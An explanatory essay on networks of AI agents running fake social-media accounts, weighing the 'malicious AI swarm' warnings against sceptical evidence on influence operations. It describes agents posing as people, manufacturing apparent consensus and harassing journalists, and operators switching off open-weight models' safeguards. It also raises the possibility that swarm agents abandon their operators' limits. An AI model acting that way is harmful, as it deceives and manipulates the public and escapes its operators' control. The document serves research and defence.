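# Networks of AI agents as a hazard to public opinion, markets and institutions

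## Bots, AI agents and coordinated fake accounts

Networks of AI agents are groups of programs, each built on a language model, that plan and carry out tasks online with little human input. States and private firms have begun to use them to run fake accounts on social media. Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 2026) that operators in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened the accounts themselves and filled them with false posts about politics. People with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude.

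Campaigns of this kind have revived an old worry about voters being manipulated and raised newer ones about financial markets and about public offices that must read whatever the public sends them. Press coverage tends to call everything involved a "bot", which hides differences that matter for all these worries.

### Bots, people and agents

A scripted bot is an account run by a simple program that follows fixed rules. It might repost every message with a certain hashtag, or publish a stored text on the hour. It cannot hold a conversation, and hundreds of such accounts tend to post the same words at the same time, which makes them fairly easy to spot.

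A fake account run by a person can argue, joke and answer questions. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 US election, ran accounts of this kind. One of its invented Americans, "Jenna Abrams", got a short press article about a tweet on Kim Kardashian. The agency was limited by how much work its staff could do. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, cites former employees on its obsession with counting daily posts and comments.

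An AI agent takes over much of that work. A language model alone only returns text when someone asks for it. An agent runs the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, the model picks an action, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Many agents also use files as memory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes how a network linked to an Iranian exile group used such files. They contained lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for handling accounts, which let the agent keep producing posts without a person directing each session.

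Anthropic could ban the accounts behind that network because it controls access to Claude. The operators in the New York Times report, however, used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the models' developers cannot cut off people who misuse them. In most of those cases, the operators had also switched off the models' safeguards.

An agent population is any large number of AI agents active in the same environment, whether or not one operator runs them all. One agent can run dozens of accounts, so counting fake profiles is not a way to count agents.

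### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. Some governments run their own, and other clients buy them from companies, a trade known as influence-for-hire. Platforms need a rule for deciding which networks to remove. Facebook, now part of Meta, built the best-known rule around the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour".

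Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, publicly explained the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" by contrasting it with "fake news". Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined it as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. The current definition, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, is broader. It covers a network of accounts, pages or groups under common control that deceives Meta or its users, where false identities are "central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. Earlier versions also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so the rule as worded now covers networks with no political aim.

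The rule applies whether or not a post is true. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes Facebook's reason, which was that content "isn't a reliable signal" of an influence operation. Operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that operators made. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that, among other things, promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential envoy. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with those articles, because the deception was about who was promoting them. A rule about conduct also means the platform doesn't have to judge which political claims are true.

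Much lying falls outside the rule. A politician who spreads falsehoods under her own name, for example, does not breach it. After a takedown in the Philippines, Gleicher told reporters that the accounts would have stayed up had they been authentic, according to *Takedown of accounts not related to content*, a report on the Inquirer's news site. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), objects that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree and that deciding where they begin is a value judgement. Political campaigns, for instance, routinely organise their supporters to post together. AI agents make this line harder to draw. A citizen who lets an agent write and post for her under her real name deceives nobody about who she is, but a thousand such citizens using the same agent and the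 same prompt may look much like a fake network.

### What makes a swarm

Agents could change what a fake network is able to do, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article that *Science* published in January 2026, give the most widely used name to the result. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

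1. The agents keep lasting identities and memory, so that an account can build on what it wrote last month.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives but vary their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can deploy across platforms.

Most of the features on this list existed before AI agents. The Internet Research Agency paid people to maintain lasting characters with a common purpose on several platforms. Networks of AI agents differ in that they adapt at machine speed and their operators need few people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe older coordinated networks as relying on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to push content up a platform's rankings.

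*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks in Africa, ranks AI-enabled influence on a scale of four levels. According to the study, a flood of AI-generated posts is not in itself a swarm, and neither is a set of synthetic accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule.

On the lowest rung, AI-assisted content production, people use a model to write, translate or vary messages. For example, Anthropic caught an operator in Kenya who chose the topics, talking points and hashtags and had Claude turn them into batches of 50 tweets. On the second rung, coordinated synthetic personas, people still direct the activity but spread it across many accounts with distinct identities. One example is a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake local news sites, with invented reporters and matching X accounts. On the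 third rung, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, the agents themselves respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. The top rung, which the study treats as speculative, is goal-revising swarms, whose agents also rewrite their own intermediate objectives.

Only the top rung has "swarm" in its name, but adaptive multi-agent campaigning already meets the study's definition of a swarm, and that seems the sensible place to draw the line. The dimensions behind the definition are matters of degree, and a system can rank high on one and low on another. One operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that used Claude to fabricate news in fixed batches, while a second script queued videos a month ahead. The system was automated and needed very little supervision, but Anthropic describes nothing in it that adapted to its audience. As of October 2026,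 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

### The Breakout Scale

To assess how far a network's messages travel, investigators mostly use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed for people who study operations while they are still running. These people cannot measure changes in opinion, because they rarely know what the operators wanted and too many other things move opinion at the same time. But a message has to reach a community before it can change anyone's mind there, and outsiders can track which communities it reaches. Nimmo calls the place where operators plant a message its insertion point, and the moment when it spreads organically to a new community a breakout. The examples in the table are his.

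| Category | What places an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where it began | Iranian attempts on Facebook to court supporters of Scottish independence in 2014 |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms with no spread on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese-government network of hundreds of accounts whose posts drew reactions only from each other |
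| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms, but not into mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press picked it up |
| Four | Coverage in mainstream media | Two Internet Research Agency tweets that the Los Angeles Times embedded in a 2017 article |
| Five | Repetition by a celebrity or leading politician | The actor Woody Harrelson's post of a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
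| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 theft and leak of Democratic National Committee emails, after which the committee's chair resigned |

An operation can move up or down the scale over time. Operations rarely stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads on several platforms soon attracts journalists.

Nimmo's categories measure only potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and one invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Nimmo puts the operation in Category Six because of the danger. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and an estimated 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt.

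Ratings also depend on who applies them. The highest rating Anthropic gave any 2026 operation was Category Four, for a Russian operation that broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic. The company put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the accounts that carried them. Under Nimmo's criteria, an operation that appears on several platforms without a breakout belongs in Category Two.

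A deeper problem with the scale is that some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality and fits others less well. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony meant for a roomful of diplomats at the UN Human Rights Council. A false report that moves a share price for ten minutes would also score low if hardly anyone but traders saw it.

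### Directed and undirected harm

The harms described so far are directed harms, in which one operator uses many agents to pursue a goal and intends or accepts the damage to others. Investigators can look for the operator, a platform can remove the accounts, and a court may be able to try the person responsible.

Undirected harm involves no such person. Many owners each run an agent for ordinary reasons, and the damage comes from the agents' combined effect. Suppose every seller in a market lets an agent set its prices, and the agents learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. Buyers then face tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement. Or suppose many people ask their agents to object to a planning decision. The planning office then receives mass submissions, meaning more AI-written comments or filings than it can check, though every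 sender may be real and sincere. Meta's rule covers neither case, since nobody uses a false identity.

Meta makes a related distinction in its reporting, which covers adversarial use of AI and treats "unintended behavior" separately. Its example of unintended behavior is a single pre-release model that reached a real website during a security test because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. Undirected harm from a whole population of agents is harder to trace, because there may be no faulty part to find. Directed and undirected harm can also occur together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents in a swarm develop their own norms and abandon the limits their operator set, so that a directed operation starts to do things nobody ordered.

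### Three views of the danger

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that swarms will make manipulation far more effective, chiefly through synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. Sceptics reply that fakes were already cheap and plentiful, and that more of them will change little as long as attention and trust remain hard to win. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI increases the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. A third view is that markets and institutions are more exposed than voters, because a trading program or an office that must read its post can react to a fake without anyone changing their mind.

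These views differ on questions of fact. The case that swarms endanger public opinion assumes that agents can run campaigns largely unaided, coordinate well, reach real people, persuade them and escape detection, and it weakens if any of these assumptions is false. The worry about markets depends on whether agents can move prices with false news or fake demand, and on whether trading and pricing agents unintentionally collude or fail together. The worry about institutions depends largely on whether officials can still tell real submissions from manufactured ones, and on the size of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake when fakes are known to be common.

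## The case that agent swarms will make manipulation far more effective

The fullest statement of this view is the *Science* article on malicious AI swarms by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. They start from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which seems to have achieved little. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, since people cost money, post at a limited pace and take time to learn which messages work. They expect swarms to achieve things the agency's staff could not, because agents remove most of those limits. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust,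 which a study of opinions and turnout may miss.

### What agents add to older botnets

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues name five advances, beginning with coordination. In an earlier draft, they compared older botnets, which repeat one script, to megaphones. In a swarm, one operator could run thousands of personas that choose their own words and replies and occasionally check in with a central program for a new line of argument. Investigators would have fewer commands to trace back to their source, because the agents would decide more among themselves.

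Agents can also infiltrate communities. A scripted bot could post under a hashtag, but it could not work out who belonged to a group or what they cared about. An agent can use software that maps who follows whom, pick out a community and join it with material that suits its members. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University and one of the 22 authors, gives an example in an article that Stuff republished in 2026. Agents could chat about the latest game with a sports fan and about current events with a news junkie, so that both start following the fake accounts.

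The third advance is human-like variety. Platforms usually catch coordinated accounts by their overly similar behavior, but agents can vary their slang, posting hours and realistic profile pictures. In mid-2023, Menczer's group found an early example in more than a thousand X accounts that promoted cryptocurrency scams with text from ChatGPT. These "fox8" accounts held conversations with each other and with real people, which led X's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely. The group's bot detector could not distinguish them from humans. The researchers found them only because the operators had failed to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused a request.

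Swarms could also improve themselves by constant testing. Advertisers often publish two versions of a message and keep the one that does better. The paper envisions swarms running millions of such tests, with the winning versions spreading through the swarm faster than any human team could manage. The draft was more cautious, predicting that people would still steer swarms in the near term and noting that a swarm cannot improve without a signal it can measure. That is a serious limit because changed votes are much harder to count than likes and replies, so a swarm might become very good at getting reactions without becoming any better at persuading.

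The last advance is that agents could stay in a community permanently. A campaign with human staff usually winds down when the election is over or the money runs out, but agents could spend years slowly changing a community's language, symbols and sense of who belongs. An account with two years of ordinary conversation behind it would also be more credible when it started posting about politics.

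### Synthetic consensus

The first path to harm the paper describes is synthetic consensus. Agents join many separate communities, using identities suited to each. They introduce the same claim in different words and like each other's posts. A member of one community sees her neighbours agreeing, then meets the same view among people on the other side of politics, and concludes that most people hold it. She moves her own opinion towards the supposed majority and repeats the claim, so a real person is now spreading it alongside the agents.

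Debunking a claim spread by an agent swarm may not undo its influence. As the Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* explains, the impression that "everyone is saying this" can influence people even when others contest the claim.

*Science by social media*, a 2019 study of attitudes to climate change, cites research showing that people who are unsure of their own opinions are more likely to copy a majority the larger it is. This is rational if the members of the majority formed their opinions independently. But social media users cannot see whether they did, and the views and likes that suggest a large crowd are cheap to buy.

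A standard result in statistics shows how much independence is worth. Suppose N people each estimate some quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices to which the crowd is equivalent:

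n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 1,000 voices and r = 0.1, n is 1,000 divided by 100.9, so they count as about 10 independent voices. Because n can never exceed 1/r, even a million voices with the same correlation count as no more than 10. Accounts that all push one operator's claim have a correlation close to 1 and together count as roughly one voice. A reader who takes a thousand such accounts for independent people overestimates the evidence roughly a thousandfold.

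Swarms could also make crowds of real people less informative. If people copy the fake accounts, their own judgements become more correlated. A rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 means that 1,000 voices are worth about 5 independent ones instead of about 10. The formula understates the damage in one respect, because it assumes random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas an operator's falsehood pushes everyone in the same direction. But people's judgements were never independent. People watch the same broadcasts and read each other's posts, and the paper accepts that social influence had weakened independence long before swarms. The harm therefore depends on how much correlation a swarm adds.

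### Which tactic of fake accounts does most damage

Menczer's group tried to measure the effect of fake accounts in a simulation. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the follower network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts in 2017, which followed about 180 others on average, and adds about 500 fakes. At each step, an account either posts something new or reshares one of the latest 15 messages in its feed. It tends to choose messages that are appealing, recent and popular with the accounts it follows. Every message has a quality score between zero and one, and the fakes post only messages of quality zero.

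The researchers then varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a real user follows a given fake account. Flooding means that fake accounts share a message many times to make it look popular. Deception is the probability that a fake account's message has the highest possible appeal.

| Tactic | Setting | Average quality in real users' feeds, compared with a network without fakes |
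|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10% chance of following each fake | Less than 50% |
| Flooding | Messages boosted 64-fold, with 1% infiltration | Less than 70% |
| Deception | All fake messages have maximum appeal, with 1% infiltration | About 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | Highest settings | About 40% |
| All three | Highest settings | About 30% |

Infiltration was the most harmful tactic tested, and Menczer later called it "by far the most effective". But the tests were not quite comparable. At 10% infiltration, the average user follows 50 fakes alongside 180 real accounts, while the flooding and deception tests assumed only about five fakes per user. Much lower levels of infiltration may still matter. Using an earlier version of the model with an artificial network, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that quality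 dropped sharply once people followed about 1% of the fakes.

Truong and colleagues were surprised to find that average quality across the network was higher when the fake accounts concentrated on users with many followers than when they picked up followers at random. The targets' feeds filled with junk messages that crowded each other out, and most other users escaped them. The same happened when the fake accounts concentrated on liberals or on conservatives. This result is in some tension with the *Science* article's emphasis on precise targeting, although an operator who wants to sway one community does not need to reach the rest.

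The simulation supports less of the swarm argument than it may seem to. The *Science* article cites it when describing agents winning followers in vulnerable communities, but the model takes the number of followers as an input. It contains no language models or conversation. It measures the quality of what people see, and Truong and colleagues state that they did not explore whether fakes can drive a network to consensus on a particular opinion. They also left out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow, which make up a growing share of many feeds. The result is best read as a conditional claim that feeds get much worse if fake accounts gain many followers.

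### Separate realities, harassment and doubt

A swarm could also divide people by giving each community its own misleading account of events, written in that community's language and tailored to its emotional triggers. Farmers might read that a city is stealing their water while the city's residents read that the farmers are wasting it. Compromise becomes harder when the two sides no longer share the basic facts. Such text may also end up in the training data of chatbots.

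Harassment works differently, because the operator does not have to change anyone's opinion. Possible targets include politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists, along with the people around them. Thousands of personas would send a journalist abuse tailored to her, read how she responds and adjust. The abuse would look like spontaneous public anger, whereas ordinary trolling can look organised. Investigators would need time to show that the accounts were connected. If she left public life before then, the operator would have succeeded even if the platform later deleted every account.

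Harassment by swarms may be the strongest part of the case. It only has to exhaust one person, whereas synthetic consensus has to deceive a large audience, so doubts about mass persuasion barely apply to it. However, the article gives no example of a swarm doing this, and the abuse must still reach its target. A writer who is targeted can close her replies or filter out strangers, though she would then lose touch with her readers.

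The most far-reaching effect would be on public institutions. People often accept a court ruling or an election result they dislike because they trust the procedure behind it, and most cannot check a vote count or an unemployment figure themselves. Agents could spread small, growing doubts about courts, electoral commissions and statistics offices until people stopped trusting them. A government might then find it easier to postpone an election or reject a certified result, especially if deepfakes of invented civic leaders called for it. The source paper introduces this scenario with the words "taken to extremes", and it would require someone in power willing to use the opportunity.

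Some operators may welcome being caught, because news that many accounts are fake makes people suspicious of real ones. A critic can then dismiss a genuine opponent as a bot. Users and ranking algorithms may respond by relying on follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary citizens. A swarm could therefore narrow public debate even if it persuaded no one.

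### What the authors call documented and what conditional

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they mix documented trends with projections. Their documented examples are deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets that now influence debates, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs. They also say that trust in online speech is already declining and that people are already retreating into private groups. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues add that the components of a swarm, such as memory and consistent personas, are emerging. None of this evidence shows a swarm causing any of the harms described above.

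The authors call the paths to harm "conditional claims that may materialize". The main condition is how platforms make money. The authors expect more harm where ranking and advertising reward engagement whether or not it is authentic, and they think most large platforms work this way today. Some of their proposed remedies, such as denying revenue to content that swarms spread, aim to change those incentives. Menczer, writing alone, goes further and calls the threat "no longer theoretical" because operators are already using these tactics. His main example is fox8, which was selling cryptocurrency scams.

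The paper also lists trends that could reduce the danger. People are growing more sceptical of unverified content and turning to smaller communities and to outlets that are accountable for what they publish. Smaller groups can have better norms, but their members may meet fewer opposing views. Platforms also have a reason to act, because they lose money if disgusted users leave. According to the paper, they probably still won't remove all fake activity, and will instead tolerate whatever level keeps engagement high and users from leaving.

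The paper states one step in its case as fact, not as a conditional claim. In describing synthetic consensus, it says that citizens "then update opinions according to peer norms more than evidence". It cites no study for this, although much of the case depends on it.

### From apparent agreement to changed conduct

Synthetic consensus changes what people do only if they notice the apparent agreement, believe it is genuine, are swayed by it and then act. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before.

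Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the early stages in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They had a language model reword posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. About 400 people saw the reworded posts, another 400 saw identical copies and the rest saw unrelated material. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts people saw repeated the campaign's message.

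The reworded posts raised people's estimates of how many others accepted the false story by only 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Identical copies had no significant effect, but the difference between the two versions was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that varied wording makes a campaign more effective. Neither version significantly raised belief across the whole sample. In an exploratory analysis, the reworded posts increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans, who already believed them more than Democrats did. People were no more willing to share the reworded posts, while identical copies made them less willing.

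Live conversation with several agents seems to have a stronger effect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. On questions of value, which are common in politics, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and became more committed to their original view. This suggests that agents must seem independent to be effective, which fits the swarm argument, but also that a clumsy swarm may strengthen the opinions it attacks.

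A swarm might persuade people more effectively by staging a few conversions than by having many agents repeat the same view. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a dialogue experiment on eating habits in which people changed their attitudes more after watching another AI agent come to accept the argument. If that agent held out to the end, they changed less than a control group did.

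Evidence on behaviour is scarcer and mixed. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, reports that campaigns telling people what others do or approve of have had small effects on drinking, smoking and sexual behaviour. But it also describes students who drink more because they overestimate how acceptable their peers find binge drinking, so a false impression of agreement can affect behaviour, at least when it concerns people one spends time with. Fake accounts can also change behaviour online. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment by Munger in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets, and some bot profiles led those people to post less racist content. However, these bots rebuked individuals directly rather than creating the appearance of a majority.

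The best evidence for the swarm argument comes from an experiment in Israel. For *A novel momentum-based intervention sustains real-life participation in a social movement* (2026), Cohen-Eick, Shuman and colleagues worked with organisers of the 2023 protests against the government's judicial reforms. They randomly divided 1,218 people into four groups. One saw videos and posters with the message that the protest was growing and nearing its goal, two saw appeals to identity or morality, and a control group saw nothing. Participation fell over time, but two and a half months later the odds of having protested that week were 2.15 times as high in the first group as in the control group.

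The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but their 95% interval, from 0.64 to 7.26, is wide enough to include no effect. They found no significant difference during the week of the campaign, and none at any point between the growth message and the appeal to identity. The growth message also described a real and very large movement, and it promised progress as well as numbers. A swarm copying this approach would have to invent a movement or join an existing one. Joining one looks easier, and would make swarms more useful for keeping existing supporters active than for creating new ones.

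These studies provide little evidence about permanent presence, the advance that should matter most. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues typically finished in under nine minutes, and those in the group chats took about half an hour. Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, because repetition over weeks usually affects belief more than repetition in one sitting. They may be right, but months of contact would also give people more chances to notice that something was wrong.

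## The case that more and cheaper fakes change little

Sceptics accept that AI makes fake text, images and accounts cheaper, but doubt that price was ever what held operators back. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and persuasion, made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). Commentators feared that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and tailored to each reader. The researchers replied that the internet already held far more false material than people consumed, that crude fakes already satisfied those inclined to believe them, and that there was little evidence that tailoring adds much.

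Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, tested the idea in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using examples of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine WIRED had collected. Half of the uses were not deceptive. For the rest, they estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI and found that it would still have been cheap. They concluded that efforts to reduce misinformation should look at the demand for it, because the supply was never scarce.

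### Attention, trust and demand

Simon and Altay (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They break the fear of a flood of fakes into three premises: AI helps liars more than it helps honest writers, the fakes reach people and hold their attention, and those people find them persuasive. They grant the first premise for the sake of argument and concentrate on the second, which they call the main bottleneck. A false post has no effect until someone sees it, and people can't take in more posts just because more are online. Voters in an election already receive more political messages than they can read.

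Limited attention alone does not protect people, because fakes could take a larger share of it. In the simulation by Menczer's group, junk pushed out better material once the fakes had enough followers. The sceptics must therefore also argue that fakes will struggle to win a larger share. Simon and Altay offer two reasons. First, most people get their political news from a few sources they know, and those sources would lose their audience if rivals caught them using AI to mislead. Second, people who consume a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it. For example, people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. More misinformation would matter only if these people could not already find what they wanted.

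Simon and Altay allow for one exception, which is that a few fakes might make up much of what a searcher finds on subjects about which little has been published, known as data voids. They see no clear reason why AI-written fakes would do better there than other material, but their argument implies that a small town's council election is a more promising target than a presidential race.

Even operators who can pay for attention may get little from it. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet the political scientists Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine new experiments of their own gave the same average. In a later experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754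 advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. A covert network usually has less money than a campaign and no candidate's name to attract attention. The comparison is imperfect, however, because voters know that advertisements are meant to persuade them, whereas the operators of a swarm try to hide that purpose.

Simon and Altay accept that talking to a language model can change people's opinions, but note that participants in the experiments that showed this were paid to take part. An operator outside the laboratory would first have to find people willing to talk to the model.

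### What networks achieved before AI agents

The best-known study of a real network, published by Gregory Eady and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2023, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election year and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and exposure was heaviest among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month before the vote, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

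The study was not a randomised experiment, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. It also left out the agency's activity on Facebook and the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails. But it undermines the popular belief that the agency's tweets swung many votes. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) cites a second study, by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that the Russian campaign of 2017 did not affect political attitudes either.

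Other operations fail because they reach few readers. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copies the websites of newspapers such as Der Spiegel and the Guardian and fills the copies with false articles. Few people would find a cloned site on their own, so the operators buy social media advertisements that link to it. Meta reports that it blocks most of these advertisements before anyone sees them. Cheaper articles would not help Doppelganger much, because its difficulty is reaching readers. However, Meta is describing its own work, and the protection lasts only as long as platforms keep blocking the advertisements.

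Ichikawa and colleagues studied a much larger population of fake accounts. They took all the posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's software had labelled as Japanese and found many accounts that actually wrote in Chinese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if at least half its posts were such texts, and found 734,173 of these accounts, with about 495 million posts.

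When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of these accounts, compared with 22% in a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The median account had lasted less than two days between its first and last post. Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims. The rest were mostly offers of easy money, good wishes, remarks about everyday topics such as the weather, and strings of words with no message. More than half of the accounts' mentions and most of their visible conversation were directed at other accounts in the same population. In large threads that began with a coordinated post, most reactions came from coordinated accounts. Posts with explicit sexual or illegal content were an exception, drawing about 40% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-speaking population. This fits the sceptics' view that demand determines what spreads.

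Many of these accounts may have been trying to earn money from X. Their activity jumped in November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai and five days after X began paying users according to the engagement they received. Only three of about 207,000 posts with text contained words that people looking for news of the attack would search for, which suggests that the aim was not to bury that news. Words about X's payments were seven times as common as in posts by other Chinese-language users. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because ordinary Chinese-language accounts also became more active on the day these accounts' activity jumped.

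The study is weaker evidence about Japanese politics than it first appears. It excluded accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, which an operator trying to sway Japanese voters would presumably use. The suspension rate also does not show how quickly X acted, and the accounts published almost half a billion posts.

Political activity was also a small part of another large network. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes X's announcement that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, posted about American AI and energy policy.

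Networks with a clearer political purpose have not necessarily reached more people. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) searched 4.5 million tweets from the last months of 2023 and found 11 coordinated groups totalling 541 accounts. The groups mostly reposted the same few accounts or copied and pasted text, and the accounts they promoted generally received little engagement from outsiders. Of 191 heavily amplified posts the researchers checked, 12 were misleading. One of the researchers, Menczer, is also among those warning about swarms.

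If the cost of text had been holding operators back, they should have published far more once they had AI. The evidence is mixed. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the research company Graphika, found that campaigns using AI had become faster and larger, but the quality of their material remained low. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, based on monitoring by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026, while the number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company thinks the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts instead. Graphika studied campaigns already known to use AI, which may explain part of the difference. Either finding gives the sceptics some support, but better posts are a greater problem for their case than more posts, since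 quality might help an account win attention.

### Forecasts and outcomes in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, one commentator predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Simon and Altay collected what investigators found after the elections.

| Where | What investigators counted | Amount involving AI |
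|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Less than 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI fakes during the general election | 16 cases |
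| European Union and France | Viral AI fakes during both elections | 11 cases |

Most of the misleading material took familiar forms, such as real photographs with false captions, invented quotes and unfounded claims about voting machines. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said that politicians supplied plenty of misinformation without AI.

Fact-checkers can often recognise a deepfake video, but they have a much harder time telling whether a model wrote an ordinary-looking comment. A swarm of fake accounts that used AI to chat and agree with each other would therefore hardly appear in these counts. The counts are good evidence that deepfakes did not flood the elections, but weak evidence about AI personas.

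Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio clip of the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay consider the clip's effect unclear, because many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia. In the United States, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary. According to the Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't*, the call did not appear to make much difference.

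American intelligence agencies reached a similar view of foreign campaigns, saying in September 2024 that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of them but had not revolutionised them. People familiar with a classified assessment completed in 2025 told Matishak (*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, 2026) that it found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. Matishak's sources do not say how the agencies defined success or whether they tried to measure changes in opinion, so the finding is weaker evidence about persuasion than the headline suggests.

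### The 2026 midterms

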